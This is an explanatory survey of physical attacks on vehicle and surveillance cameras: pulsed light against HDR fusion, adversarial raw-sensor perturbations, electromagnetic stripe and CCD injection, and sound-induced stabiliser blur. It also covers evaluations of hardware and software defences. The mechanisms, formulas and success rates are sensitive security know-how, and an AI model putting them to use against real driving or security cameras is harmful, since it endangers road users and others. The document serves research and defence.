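FLASH works best from close by, in the dark and with the lamp pointing straight at the camera. The light that reaches the camera is roughly proportional to

P · g(θ) / (d² + h²)

where P is the lamp's power, g(θ) describes how the beam weakens away from its centre, d is the horizontal distance and h the difference in height. Domeke and colleagues first tested these factors in a computer simulation. At night and from 4 metres, a tenfold increase in power raised the darkening from 15% to 80%. In daylight, the same increase changed the brightness by less than 4%. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

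Tests with the iPhone showed a similar pattern, except that the median frame became brighter than with the lamp off. The increase was about 61 pixel-value units at 2 metres and 13 at 8 metres. Turning the lamp 30 degrees away from the camera reduced the increase from 61 units to 15.

Even a little ordinary light made a large difference. The median rose by about 60 units in complete darkness but fell by 6 at 27 lux and by 5 at 239 lux. Even sunset is brighter than 239 lux, so FLASH seems mainly a threat at night or in dark rooms.

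### The test on a parked car

The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a windscreen-mounted device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues parked a car outdoors and put the lamp 3 metres in front of the device's camera, at the same height. They filmed a traffic cone, a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, both with the lamp pulsing and with it off.

The area around the cone lost at least half of its brightness in 23 of 100 frames. In the worst frame, the cone's contrast with its surroundings fell by 90.8%. Contrast here is the difference in average brightness between the cone and its surroundings, divided by the variation in brightness within the two areas.

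These losses were intermittent, since the cone's area was more than three times as bright as normal in the median frame. The sign and the pedestrian became brighter in every frame, and by this measure they also stood out more from the background. Glare and lens flare still covered other parts of the view.

OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path on the empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under FLASH it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues had no access to the software's internal detections or plans, so we can't tell from the missing path what the software had recognised.

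The parked-car test also had no steady-light control, and a bright lamp 3 metres from the lens would cause glare even without pulses. Some frames contained a dark horizontal band much like a rolling-shutter stripe. The test shows that pulsed light can spoil this camera's picture, but not how much of the damage came from HDR fusion.

### Fooling one image processor and not another

A small change to the raw sensor readings can make a network misclassify the picture from one camera's image signal processor (ISP) but not from another's. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) demonstrated this with four ISPs, each feeding a ResNet-101 classifier. Two were commercial chips. The other two were simple programs that filled in the missing colours, and one of them also smoothed out noise.

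Designing such a change requires knowing how each raw reading affects the classifier's output, but the chips' inner workings are secret. Phan and colleagues trained a second neural network to imitate each chip, using raw images and the chip's finished versions. The network's pictures looked right, but attacks designed with it often failed on the real chip. They then trained it further on slightly altered versions of the images they wanted to attack, so that it also copied the chip's response to small disturbances.

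For a raw image x, the computer looks for a small change δ that minimises

J(f(x + δ), k) + Σ J(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

Here f is the target ISP combined with the classifier, k is the wrong label the attacker wants, and each fᵢ is the classifier behind one of the other ISPs. J is small when its two arguments agree. The first term pushes the target camera's prediction towards the wrong label, and the sum keeps the other cameras' predictions unchanged. A limit on the size of δ keeps the change hard to see.

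Phan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which they displayed on a monitor and photographed. The success rates below are the shares of pictures that the classifier gave the chosen wrong label through the target ISP. The error rates are the shares that it got wrong through one of the other three.

| Target ISP | Success with the first term only | Errors through other ISPs | Success with both terms | Errors through other ISPs |
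|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 chip | 93.5% | 28% to 40% | 92.2% | 0% to 4% |
| ARM Mali C71 chip | 94.4% | 15% to 34% | 93.8% | 0% to 5% |
| Colour filling and smoothing | 97.3% | 19% to 94% | 97.3% | 0% to 5% |
| Colour filling only | 98.2% | 23% to 40% | 98.2% | 0% to 5% |

Making the attack selective barely weakened it. The chips process the same raw values differently enough that a pattern can be harmful in one chip's output and harmless noise in another's. In one example, the Mali chip suppressed the added pattern in the dark parts of the picture. A manufacturer that tests a network with one ISP therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

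This version would be hard to use outside a laboratory, because Phan and colleagues added the change directly to the raw data after the camera had taken the picture. An attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP, and a new change for every picture.

A second experiment, which needed no such access, used an altered pattern on the monitor to target one of two lenses, with the same Mali chip behind both. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time through the target lens and caused errors less than 10% of the time through the other. The patterns had a distinctive mix of coarse and fine detail, probably because each lens blurs fine detail differently. The experiment did not include real objects or changing viewpoints.

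### Electromagnetic waves and lost rows

Xiao and colleagues explain that a wire in a camera picks up electromagnetic waves best when it is about a quarter as long as the wave. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the cable between the sensor and the ISP picks up such waves, which corrupt the picture before any processing.

A camera usually sends its picture one row at a time, with a code that reveals transmission errors. Jiang and colleagues studied a small camera connected to a Raspberry Pi computer and found that the computer discards any row with errors it can't correct. The next good row then takes the lost row's place, and everything below moves up.

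This changes the colours because the rows of a Bayer sensor alternate. One row has blue and green filters, and the next has green and red. After one lost row, the ISP treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green. Sensors usually record more green, so a grey wall might give raw values of 50 for red, 100 for green and 60 for blue. After the shift, red and blue both become 100 and green becomes about 55, which makes the wall purple. A second lost row puts the colours back in order, so the picture shows a purple stripe between the two lost rows. If many rows are missing, the picture can combine parts of two successive frames.

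Jiang and colleagues caused such stripes in eight commercial cameras from up to 30 centimetres away, without opening them. A single stripe could hide an object, create a false one or change an object's label. Counting any of these changes as a success, the maximum success rate was 98.5% for object detectors and 80.4% for face detectors. The researchers made only preliminary tests of attacks on a particular object, so these figures are better evidence that stripes disrupt detection than that an attacker can choose the error.

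The number of stripes matters a great deal. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, added simulated ones to 10,000 road photographs by swapping the colours in the same way. In clear weather, the AP of YOLOP, a network for driving, fell as follows:

| Stripes in the picture | None | 1 to 6 | 7 to 12 | 13 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP for traffic objects | 75.5% | 64.8% | 43.8% | 25.5% |

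The network's score for marking the drivable part of the road fell much less, from 91.3% to 80.7%. A large area of road remains recognisable under a few purple stripes, but a stripe can cover most of a distant car. This would also explain why detection fell furthest on highways, to 21.2%.

Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against 300 pictures from real electromagnetic attacks. They found no statistically significant difference in how much the simulated and real pictures worsened detectors' performance. This supports the simulation but doesn't prove that its effects are equivalent to those of real attacks.

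Electromagnetic waves can also change an image's colours without removing any rows. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that produced translucent red, green and blue bands across pictures of street scenes. A check for missing data would not reveal this attack, because every row arrives. The waves probably affect the pixel signals before the sensor turns them into numbers, but the exact cause is unknown.

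The bands harmed some newer detectors more than older ones. YOLO11, released in 2024, found 70.9% of the objects in the clean pictures and 55.0% in the attacked ones. The rate for the much older Faster R-CNN barely changed, from 74.2% to 73.5%. The test covered 93 scenes on a screen, with the antenna about 5 centimetres from an exposed cable, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a camera in a metal housing.

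These results are for CMOS sensors, the type in most cameras. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers have had finer control over CCD sensors, an older type still common in scientific and industrial equipment, and could insert patterns of their choice. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) reports that the effect on CMOS sensors varies with the system and its surroundings, so it is hard to predict one camera's response from another's.

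### Sound that blurs the picture

Many cameras use motion sensors to detect shaking and a stabiliser to compensate by shifting the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture. The motion sensors contain tiny masses that move when the camera does. Sound at the right pitch makes a mass vibrate strongly, so the sensor registers movement that isn't happening. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this to make the stabiliser of a motionless camera blur the picture.

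The blur depends on the false movement and the exposure time T. If the motion sensor reports a rotation about the camera's viewing direction at speed ω, the stabiliser turns the picture through an angle

β = ω · T

during the exposure. At 0.5 radians per second, an exposure of 1/50 of a second gives 0.01 radians, which smears a point 1,000 pixels from the centre over 10 pixels. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second reduces the smear to half a pixel. Short exposures therefore protect against this attack, although they make rolling-shutter stripes sharper.

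For a false sideways acceleration a, the shift is

L = f · a · T² / (2u)

where f is the focal length in pixels and u the distance to the object. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 1/50 of a second, an acceleration as strong as gravity would shift a car 10 metres away by only a fifth of a pixel. False rotation is probably much more useful to the attacker, unless the stabiliser builds up speed over several frames.

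Ji and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for harmful combinations of rotation and acceleration, relying only on the detector's labels, boxes and confidence scores. In simulation, blur could hide every object they targeted from all five detectors, including the one in Apollo. Creating a chosen object was harder. They could make Faster R-CNN detect a false car in 88.7% of one set of road pictures, but a false stop sign in only 3.1%. A smear can easily resemble the side of a car but is less likely to match the specific shape and colour of a stop sign.

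They then played sound at a Samsung S20 phone in a car travelling at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. Attempts to hide an object succeeded in 98.3% of frames on average, attempts to create one in 43.7%, and attempts to change a label in 43.1%. The success rate for creating an object ranged from 17.1% on a city lane to 75.7% at a crossroads. These averages come from only 12 five-second videos.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The speaker was inside the car, about 10 centimetres from the phone, and before each attack the researchers took a clear picture of the scene and computed a blur for it. In a separate test, they disturbed the phone's motion sensor from 1.1 metres away. They did not attack a camera built into a car, and they assumed in their blur model that the stabiliser exactly cancels the movement reported by the sensor.

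Sound can also shake cameras without a stabiliser. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, played low-pitched sounds to a webcam whose lightweight autofocus lens can move slightly. In two narrow ranges of pitch, the share of YOLO11's detections with at least 50% confidence fell by nearly 10%. Low sounds can travel farther than the ultrasound used in earlier attacks, but the researchers had fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker. Most of the shaking may have passed directly through the mount, so the test doesn't show that sound from across a room would have the same effect.

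## Can different hardware prevent these attacks?

Different hardware can prevent some of these attacks, but each change leaves the camera vulnerable to others. For example, a global-shutter sensor removes the stripes that timed light produces, but a lens sticker still works on it. Most hardware defences are suggestions at the end of papers about attacks, and researchers have tested few of them.

| Hardware | What it should stop | What it leaves | Evidence |
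|---|---|---|---|
| Global shutter | Rolling-shutter stripes | Blinding, stickers, scratches, extra lenses | No stripes on the one camera tested |
| Random row order or starting row | Stripes held on one object | Marks on the lens, glare | Simulated pictures |
| Flicker-suppressing sensor | Sharp stripes | Marks on the lens, false blur | No test against an attack |
| Single-shot HDR sensor | Pulsed light that upsets HDR fusion | Stripes, if it has a rolling shutter | No test against an attack |
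| Infrared filter | Infrared light | Visible light | Reported for one laser attack |
| Tamper sensors and inspection | Some physical access | Light and radio waves from a distance | No test against an attack |
| Extra cameras, lidar or radar | Some errors in a single sensor | Attacks on whatever only the camera can record | Simulated tests of camera-radar systems |

### Global shutters

In laser tests by Köhler and colleagues, the seven cameras with rolling shutters recorded stripes and the one with a global shutter did not. One camera is a small sample, but the result follows from how a global shutter works.

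The laser can still blind a global-shutter camera, but blinding is much easier to detect than the stripe attacks. In a simulation, Köhler and colleagues compared each frame with the one before and set an alarm threshold that ordinary video never crossed. At the sunny-day exposure, the alarm caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks.

A global shutter may protect traffic light recognition less completely. Yan and colleagues list it as a defence against their coloured laser band, but the laser would then tint the whole picture instead of one band. In their tests, very tall bands made the detector less confident that a traffic light was there. A missed light is therefore the most likely result, though a misread colour is still possible.

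Stickers, scratches and extra lenses don't depend on the row-by-row readout, and pulsed light can still make successive HDR exposures inconsistent with each other. The spinning infrared lights described earlier should also work with either a rolling or a global shutter.

The main expense of a global shutter is the extra memory it needs. Köhler and colleagues give no prices, but they point out that manufacturers have to choose the shutter at the design stage and that replacing cameras in existing systems costs far more. On a chip of the same size, the memory also leaves less room for the photodiodes, which tends to make pictures noisier in dim light.

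### The weakness of CCD sensors

The global-shutter camera in that comparison had a CCD sensor. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used radio waves to change the brightness of individual pixels in a camera from the same product line.

A CMOS sensor measures the charge at each pixel. A CCD moves all the charges along a shared path to a single circuit, which amplifies and measures them one after another. Radio waves can induce extra charge along that path, and the amplifier then boosts it too. The measured brightness is

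Y = α · (C_l + C_m)

where α is the gain, C_l the charge from the scene and C_m the charge the attacker adds. With a gain of 2 and a scene charge of 30, a pixel has a brightness of 60. An added charge of 20 raises it to 100. The attacker can't add a negative charge, so the attack only brightens pixels.

Because the circuit measures one pixel at a time, an attacker can draw a picture by changing the strength of the radio signal once per pixel. For a sensor with a million pixels and 30 frames per second, this requires 30 million changes per second. An attacker who can't watch the video doesn't know when a frame starts, so the drawing appears in a random place and may continue into the next frame. Its colours are also unpredictable, since the attacker can't tell which colour filter covers the pixel being measured.

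Köhler and colleagues placed the antenna 3 centimetres from the camera in a dark, shielded box and used it to add a conference banner to the picture. Google's image-recognition service read the text on the banner. They also put a cardboard box with two barcodes in front of the camera and recorded 500 frames with radio noise and 500 without at each camera setting. Without noise, software read the barcodes more than 99% of the time at most settings. With noise, the rate fell as low as 1%, although a person could barely notice the noise. Longer exposures gave the bars more contrast and weakened the attack.

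With a 0.1-watt transmitter, the distortion had largely disappeared at a distance of 50 centimetres. A stronger transmitter should reach farther, but the shielded box was too small to test this. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported inserting any greyscale or coloured image into a CCD camera in normal light.

The same radio test had no effect on two CMOS cameras. Jiang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, later corrupted pictures from CMOS cameras at close range, but with less control over individual pixels. Replacing a rolling-shutter CMOS sensor with a CCD removes the stripes but gives a nearby attacker finer control over pixels. A CMOS sensor with a global shutter would avoid the CCD's long shared path and may be the better choice, but neither study by Köhler's group included one.

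Köhler and colleagues discuss several protections for CCD cameras but tested none of them. A metal mesh over the sensor would weaken the radio waves, but it would also degrade the picture and trap heat, which adds noise. A second sensor beside the first, blocked from light, would record only the injected signal, so the camera could subtract it, but this would double the size and probably the price. The cheapest idea is to take occasional frames at the shortest possible exposure, at times the attacker can't predict. These frames should be almost black, so any bright pattern in them would reveal the attack. In strong sunlight, however, even the shortest exposure may not be dark enough.

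### Changing the order or timing of the rows

It might be cheaper to keep the rolling shutter but make its timing unpredictable. Yan and colleagues propose exposing the rows in a random order or starting each frame at a random row. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* also suggests shuffling the rows.

Suppose a laser pulse lights 60 of a sensor's 1,000 rows, and a traffic light covers 40 rows of the picture. With the usual row order, the 60 rows form a band that can cover the whole traffic light. With a random order, they scatter across the picture and on average only 2.4 fall on the traffic light, so its colour should hardly change.

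Scattering may not help as much against an attacker who only wants to disrupt detection. On a cloudy day, the 30 laser flashes per picture described earlier reach more than half of the visible rows. A random order would spread those rows over every object as very fine lines, and in tests by Köhler and colleagues, thin bands hid more objects than thick ones. But shrinking the picture before it reaches the network would average neighbouring rows and turn many of the lines into haze, so only a test could show which effect is stronger.

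Reading the rows in a random order also distorts moving objects. If a car moves sideways through the picture at 600 pixels per second and the sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows, the car moves 12 pixels in that time. An ordinary rolling shutter spreads this shift evenly from top to bottom, so the car looks slightly slanted. With shuffled rows, neighbouring rows could be up to 12 pixels out of line, and the camera would have to correct the jagged edges.

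Starting each frame at a random row avoids most of this damage because neighbouring rows are still read one after another, except at one break. The laser band would jump to a new height in every frame. In the example above, it would completely cover the traffic light in only about 2% of frames, or about one frame in Apollo's 45-frame window. An attack that fills the whole picture with stripes could still cause errors, but the wrong label would probably keep changing.

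Neither group built or attacked a sensor with randomised rows. Yan and colleagues simulated the random order on pictures, and the band broke up. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* cites photography research from 2010 and 2022 on coded and shuffled row orders, but that work was about capturing changes over time, not security.

Domeke and colleagues suggest a similar defence against pulsed light, but they did not test it either. The camera would shift the start of its frames or HDR exposures by small random amounts. This would require changing the camera's control software and could disrupt systems that expect frames at regular intervals.

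### Sensors that suppress flicker

LED traffic lights and brake lamps often flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can take a picture while the light is off. Manufacturers therefore sell car camera sensors designed to suppress LED flicker. Domeke and colleagues cite one example, OmniVision's OX08B40, which combines flicker suppression with HDR.

One defence is a longer exposure. If a lamp flashes 100 times per second, an exposure of 10 milliseconds always includes one full cycle. An exposure that long should also blur an attacker's stripes. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the targeted version of GhostStripe never produced its chosen label at an exposure of 4 milliseconds, although it still caused other errors at short distances.

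In daylight, a long exposure would saturate an ordinary sensor. On a sunny day, the surveillance camera used by Köhler and colleagues had an exposure of 32 microseconds, about 300 times shorter than 10 milliseconds. A flicker-suppressing sensor therefore needs less sensitive photodiodes or some other way to limit the light. If it also takes a short exposure to keep moving objects sharp, that exposure could still add stripes to the finished picture. Longer exposures also increase the false blur that sound can cause and help the attack that uses spinning infrared lights.

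Another method combines several exposures so that at least one catches the lamp while it is on. An attacker's pulsed lamp can make those exposures differ from one another, which is the weakness FLASH exploits. None of the studies of stripe attacks reports testing a sensor designed to suppress flicker.

### Single-shot HDR sensors

Some HDR sensors record bright and dark detail at the same time. In a split-diode sensor, for instance, each pixel has a large photodiode for dark areas and a small one that is slower to saturate. If a light pulse doubles the light on the pixel, both readings double, so they still agree, whereas readings from separate exposures might not.

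Domeke and colleagues therefore don't expect FLASH to work directly on split-diode sensors or on two related designs, sub-pixel and multi-tap sensors. They left all three out of their experiments, so this is a prediction based on the sensors' design. They say only that these sensors reduce the time gap between exposures, not that they remove it.

A single-shot HDR sensor with a rolling shutter still reads its rows one after another, so stripes remain possible. A manufacturer who wants protection from both attacks would need a global shutter as well.

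### Filters, covers and tamper protection

An infrared filter blocks light that people can't see but many sensors can record. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* describes an attack that reflects an infrared laser off traffic signs and works only on cameras without such a filter. The filter should also weaken other infrared attacks. It can't stop attacks that use coloured lamps or visible lasers, because the camera needs visible light to record the scene. It doesn't suit a security camera that uses infrared lamps to record at night.

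A replaceable cover makes a scratch cheaper to repair, but an attacker can put a sticker or scratch on the cover instead of the lens. A cover farther from the lens may even help an attacker who uses stickers. Suppose again that the bundle of light reaching each pixel is 2 millimetres wide and the dot is 0.5 millimetres wide. On a cover 5 millimetres in front of the lens, the dot affects light from directions spanning about 28 degrees, compared with about 14 degrees at 10 millimetres. The centre of the resulting spot in the picture is equally dark at both distances. With the farther cover, the attacker could therefore fit smaller, more detailed spots into the picture.

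Köhler and colleagues mention that surveillance cameras can be protected against paint and physical force by placing them out of reach or putting tamper sensors in their housings. They did not test whether such sensors would detect a sticker. A sensor that detects when someone opens or moves the housing would probably miss a light touch on the outer glass. Many car cameras are within reach whenever the car is parked. Tamper protection could still make the targeted version of GhostStripe harder, because it requires a sensor around the camera's power cable, but the untargeted version would still be possible.

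Regular cleaning and inspection should remove stickers, including those disguised as mud. Scratches are harder to judge because they look like ordinary wear and an inspector can't see how they affect distance estimates. Replacing any scratched cover would avoid the need to judge them. The sticker and scratch studies described earlier did not measure how often an inspector would notice the marks.

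### Extra cameras, lidar and radar

A second camera helps most if it differs from the first. GhostStripe times its light for one camera's focal length, exposure and position, so a different camera on the same car would record different stripes. The system must also make good use of the second camera's images. According to *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Apollo prioritizes its telephoto camera for reading traffic lights and keeps the wide-angle camera as a backup, so an attacker can concentrate on the telephoto. Köhler and colleagues think extra cameras add a lot of cost for little security.

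Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) don't depend on the camera's picture. Domeke and colleagues note that these sensors may still detect a pedestrian when pulsed light has ruined the camera's view, but often can't replace information such as lane markings, the wording on signs or the colour of a traffic light. A detailed map could supply some of this, such as the location of a permanent stop sign, but it wouldn't show a temporary one. Maps are also expensive to keep up to date and may not cover remote areas.

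In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much radar helps when the camera's picture is bad. They used five published networks that combine data from the two sensors. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in three dimensions, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances. The test data came from nuScenes, the driving recordings also used for the scratch attack.

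They altered the front camera's pictures in eight ways. Three were ordinary blurs, like those from dust on the lens. Four were motion blurs like those caused by sound attacks on a stabiliser, and the last imitated LensAttack, in which an extra lens is held in front of a camera. In separate tests, they left the pictures unaltered and falsified the radar's distances, added false radar points or deleted real ones.

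The table shows how the results changed from those on clean data. For the two detectors, it gives the change in AP averaged over the classes of object, where a fall is bad. For the other three networks, it gives the change in average distance error, where a rise is bad. The last column is for radar distances with an error of 200%, the largest tested. (The study lists two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and these are from the one with the lower clean error.)

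| Network | Weakest vertical blur | Strongest vertical blur | Strongest extra-lens effect | False radar distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | −20% | −25% | −26% | −4% |
| CRN | −14% | −25% | −23% | −8% |
| RC-PDA | +48% | +175% | +111% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave | +251% | +412% | +280% | +13% |
| DORN | +104% | +333% | +76% | +17% |

Zhou and colleagues say that vertical blur raises the error in distance estimates by 251% at its weakest and by about 391% at higher strengths, but those figures fit only Cam&mmWave, the most sensitive of the three networks. The errors of the other two rose much less, though still substantially.

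The networks tolerated bad radar data well, partly because they use the radar so little. Deleting 70% of the radar points worsened these measures by at most about 4%. Zhou and colleagues explain that many detectors first look for objects in the picture and then keep only the radar points that match one. This removes false radar points, but it could also remove real points from a car that the camera missed.

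The study has no results for the same tasks with the camera alone, so it can't show how much the radar reduced the damage. The researchers made the blurs by applying filters to recorded pictures, at strengths they chose, so a real sound attack or extra lens might have a weaker effect. The tests did not include stripes, stickers, lidar or attacks on both sensors at once.

### Deciding which sensor to distrust

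Even a network that relied more on radar would have to know when to do so. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how far the two sensors disagree:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

Here d_c and d_r are the distances from the camera and the radar, σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a scratched cover makes the camera put a car at 26 metres, while the radar correctly puts it at 20. With uncertainties of 2 metres and 0.5 metres, e is 6/2.5, or 2.4. If the car were at 26 metres and the radar were wrong, e would be the same, so e doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The uncertainties may not show this either, because a network can give a wrong answer with very low uncertainty.

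Earlier measurements could help the system decide which sensor to trust. If the car was 20.5 metres away a moment ago and the gap is closing slowly, 20 metres is more plausible than 26. The system could then give the camera less weight, perhaps only in the affected part of the picture, and switch to radar alone if the camera became useless. Zhou and colleagues propose this design for future work and did not test it. Earlier measurements are likely to help most when an attack starts suddenly, as with a flashing lamp. A sticker or scratch may have affected every earlier frame too, so a prediction based on those frames could contain the same error.

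With a third sensor, the system could reject a wrong distance measurement by majority vote, provided the attack doesn't affect two of the sensors. But if a laser makes a red traffic light look green to the camera, radar can't be used to detect the error because it doesn't measure colour.

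## Can software detect or repair the corrupted images?

Software can detect some of the corrupted images, but no repair tested so far makes them safe to rely on. Köhler and colleagues added a small classifier to an object detector to identify whether laser stripes were present. Its accuracy was about 99% on the test frames, though all the stripes came from one camera. For scratched lenses, He and colleagues tried flare removal, image enhancement and retraining, but large errors in estimated distance remained after each. There seems to be no published defence designed for lens stickers.

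### Comparing each frame with the last

A camera can raise an alarm when the picture changes too much from one frame to the next. Köhler and colleagues tried this on ten pairs of consecutive frames from each of 100 driving videos. They added either laser bands or the glare of a blinding attack to the second frame of a pair, then measured the change with three standard measures of image similarity.

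One way to grade such an alarm is by how often it scores an attacked pair higher than an ordinary pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1. The three measures achieved between 0.99 and 1 for blinding, but between 0.61 and 0.80 for laser bands at the sunny-day exposure of 32 microseconds, even with the longest flashes.

With the threshold from the previous section, which ordinary video never crossed, the alarm caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the band attacks. Almost everything in a driving video shifts between frames, so ordinary changes are large and faint bands add little to them. A lower threshold might work for a fixed security camera, whose picture changes much less, but this test used only driving videos.

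Köhler and colleagues give no score for long flashes at the cloudy-day exposure, the combination that hid the most objects. The alarm should detect these flashes better because their bands are brighter. But every test compared an attacked frame with a clean one, which happens only at the start of an attack. If the bands then stay still, consecutive frames look alike again and the alarm would probably stop.

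### A classifier on the detector's first layer

Köhler and colleagues then built an alarm into the object detector. It uses the output of the detector's first layer, which responds to simple features such as the edges that laser bands add. They fed this output into 32 further filters, kept each filter's strongest response anywhere in the picture, and trained a final step to decide from those 32 numbers whether to raise the alarm. Because only the strongest response counts, a band's position hardly matters. The detector has to compute its first layer anyway, so the alarm adds little computation.

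To train and test it, they laid about 6,500 recorded band patterns over frames from 180 driving videos. The table gives the results on 3,560 test frames. MobileNet, Inception and ResNet are the image networks that the two object detectors are built on.

| Object detector | Accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms | Change in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 | +0.6% |
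| SSD with Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 | +0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN with Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 | −0.1% |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 | +1.4% |

The changes in computing time are smaller than the ordinary variation between measurements, which was 4% to 5%.

The alarm does not alter the image, so its main drawback on clean images is false alarms. Even a low rate per frame produces frequent false alarms in video. Nine in 3,560 frames is one every 16 seconds at 25 frames per second, and the rate on clean frames must be higher because some of the 3,560 contained an attack. A system could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, although a scene that causes one false alarm may well cause another in the next frame.

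### Another camera, or an attacker who adapts

All the bands came from the Axis surveillance camera and a blue laser. A sensor with a different row readout time records bands of a different width, and another lens scatters the light differently. Köhler and colleagues also recorded bands with a webcam, which could have served as a second test, but they report no results for it.

The test pictures may also have been easier than real ones. When the researchers extracted the bands from their recordings, they discarded the darkest pixels, which could leave a faint artificial edge around each band. A classifier might learn to recognise that edge, which a real attack wouldn't have.

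A detector trained on one camera can fail completely on another. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 classifier to recognise covered, defocused and moved cameras. On later days from the same camera, it caught 89% of the tampered frames, with false alarms on just under 5% of normal ones. On a second camera, it caught no tampered frames at any threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. Their classifier looked for different faults from the one by Köhler and colleagues, but the result suggests that 99% on one camera is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on another.

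An attacker could also adapt. Someone with a laser can't watch the victim's video, but could try flash patterns on a copy of the detector and keep those that hide objects without setting off the alarm. The lamp attack by Sayles and colleagues leaves more room for this because a computer chooses hundreds of brightness values. Their search could minimise

J + λ · D

where J is the loss it already uses to produce the wrong label, D is the alarm's confidence that the picture contains an attack, and λ sets how much evading the alarm matters. A signal that satisfies both terms may not exist, since it has to change the first layer's output enough to mislead the rest of the network but not the alarm. Köhler and colleagues tested neither an adaptive attack nor coloured stripes from a lamp, so their suggestion that the method could protect any vision network goes well beyond the evidence.

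### Rejecting an exposure before fusion

Pulsed light disrupts HDR fusion by making the exposures inconsistent, so software could check for inconsistencies before merging them. Domeke and colleagues propose a filter that measures the brightness of each exposure and compares it with a clean or recent reference. If an exposure differs too much from the reference, the filter drops it or gives it almost no weight, and the camera builds the picture from the others.

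In the earlier example, the scene supplied 10 units of light per millisecond, and pulses that hit only the long exposure gave values of 10, 10 and 20. Dropping the long exposure brings the average back from 13.3 to 10.

Commercial cameras don't give access to their separate exposures, so Domeke and colleagues tested the filter in their own HDR software, on simulated night scenes. The filter rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error in the finished picture fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

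All 756 cases had three exposures, with extra light only in the long one. Real pulses can hit two exposures at once. In the earlier example, pulses at 3 and 13 milliseconds gave values of 10, 30 and 15. The filter rejects at most one exposure, so even if it drops the 30, the other two average 12.5. The test also didn't cover an attacker who keeps the pulses just below the threshold, or who brightens them slowly so that the recent frames used as a reference already contain the extra light.

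Dropping an exposure also loses information. The long exposure collects most of the light from dark areas, so dropping it can't restore a dark corner that a pulse has already turned black.

A harmless change, such as someone switching on a lamp between two exposures, could cause the same loss on clean video. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the perfect record on clean exposures doesn't measure it. The filter also added about 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the length of a frame at 30 frames per second. The researchers had not optimised the code, so a version built into the camera's ISP might be much faster.

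### Removing the stripes

Flickering lamps also cause bands in ordinary photographs, and several groups train networks to remove them. Kühr and colleagues count flicker reduction as one of three classes of defence at the sensor. Qu and colleagues built a dataset of flickering images for training band removal, including synthetic ones with adjustable band strength, area and frequency. *VDFP* (2026) deals with the bands that appear when someone films a screen, and uses a model of the rolling shutter to create training examples. Both address accidental flicker, and there seems to be no published test of either on stripes meant to fool a network.

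In principle, comparing several frames taken in quick succession should help software repair the image. A lamp's stripes normally roll through the picture, so a pixel that is bright in one frame may be dark in the next. In the earlier example, a pixel had a value of 85 with the lamp off and 160 with it fully on. If the camera and the object keep still, the pixel's lowest value over a few frames is close to 85, and using the lowest value for every pixel removes the stripes. This method would also remove a flashing indicator from a clean video, and it would smear anything that moves unless the software first lined up the frames.

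It would also fail against GhostStripe, which keeps the stripes stationary, according to *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. The same part of the sign may then be tinted in every frame, leaving no clean copy to borrow.

Laser bands can be even harder to remove, because a saturated pixel contains no information about the scene behind it. *VDFP* builds on an image-generating network, and such a network could fill the gap convincingly. That may be good enough for a photograph, but plausible invented detail on a road sign could be worse than a visible stripe.

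### Finding a mark that stays still while the scene moves

A mark on the lens stays in the same place in the picture while a moving car's surroundings pass behind it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, used this to find dirt. Their method adds up the differences between frames to find regions that hardly change, then checks whether the edges of those regions are blurred. The blur check separates a mark on the glass, which is far out of focus, from a caption printed on the video, which also stays still but has sharp edges.

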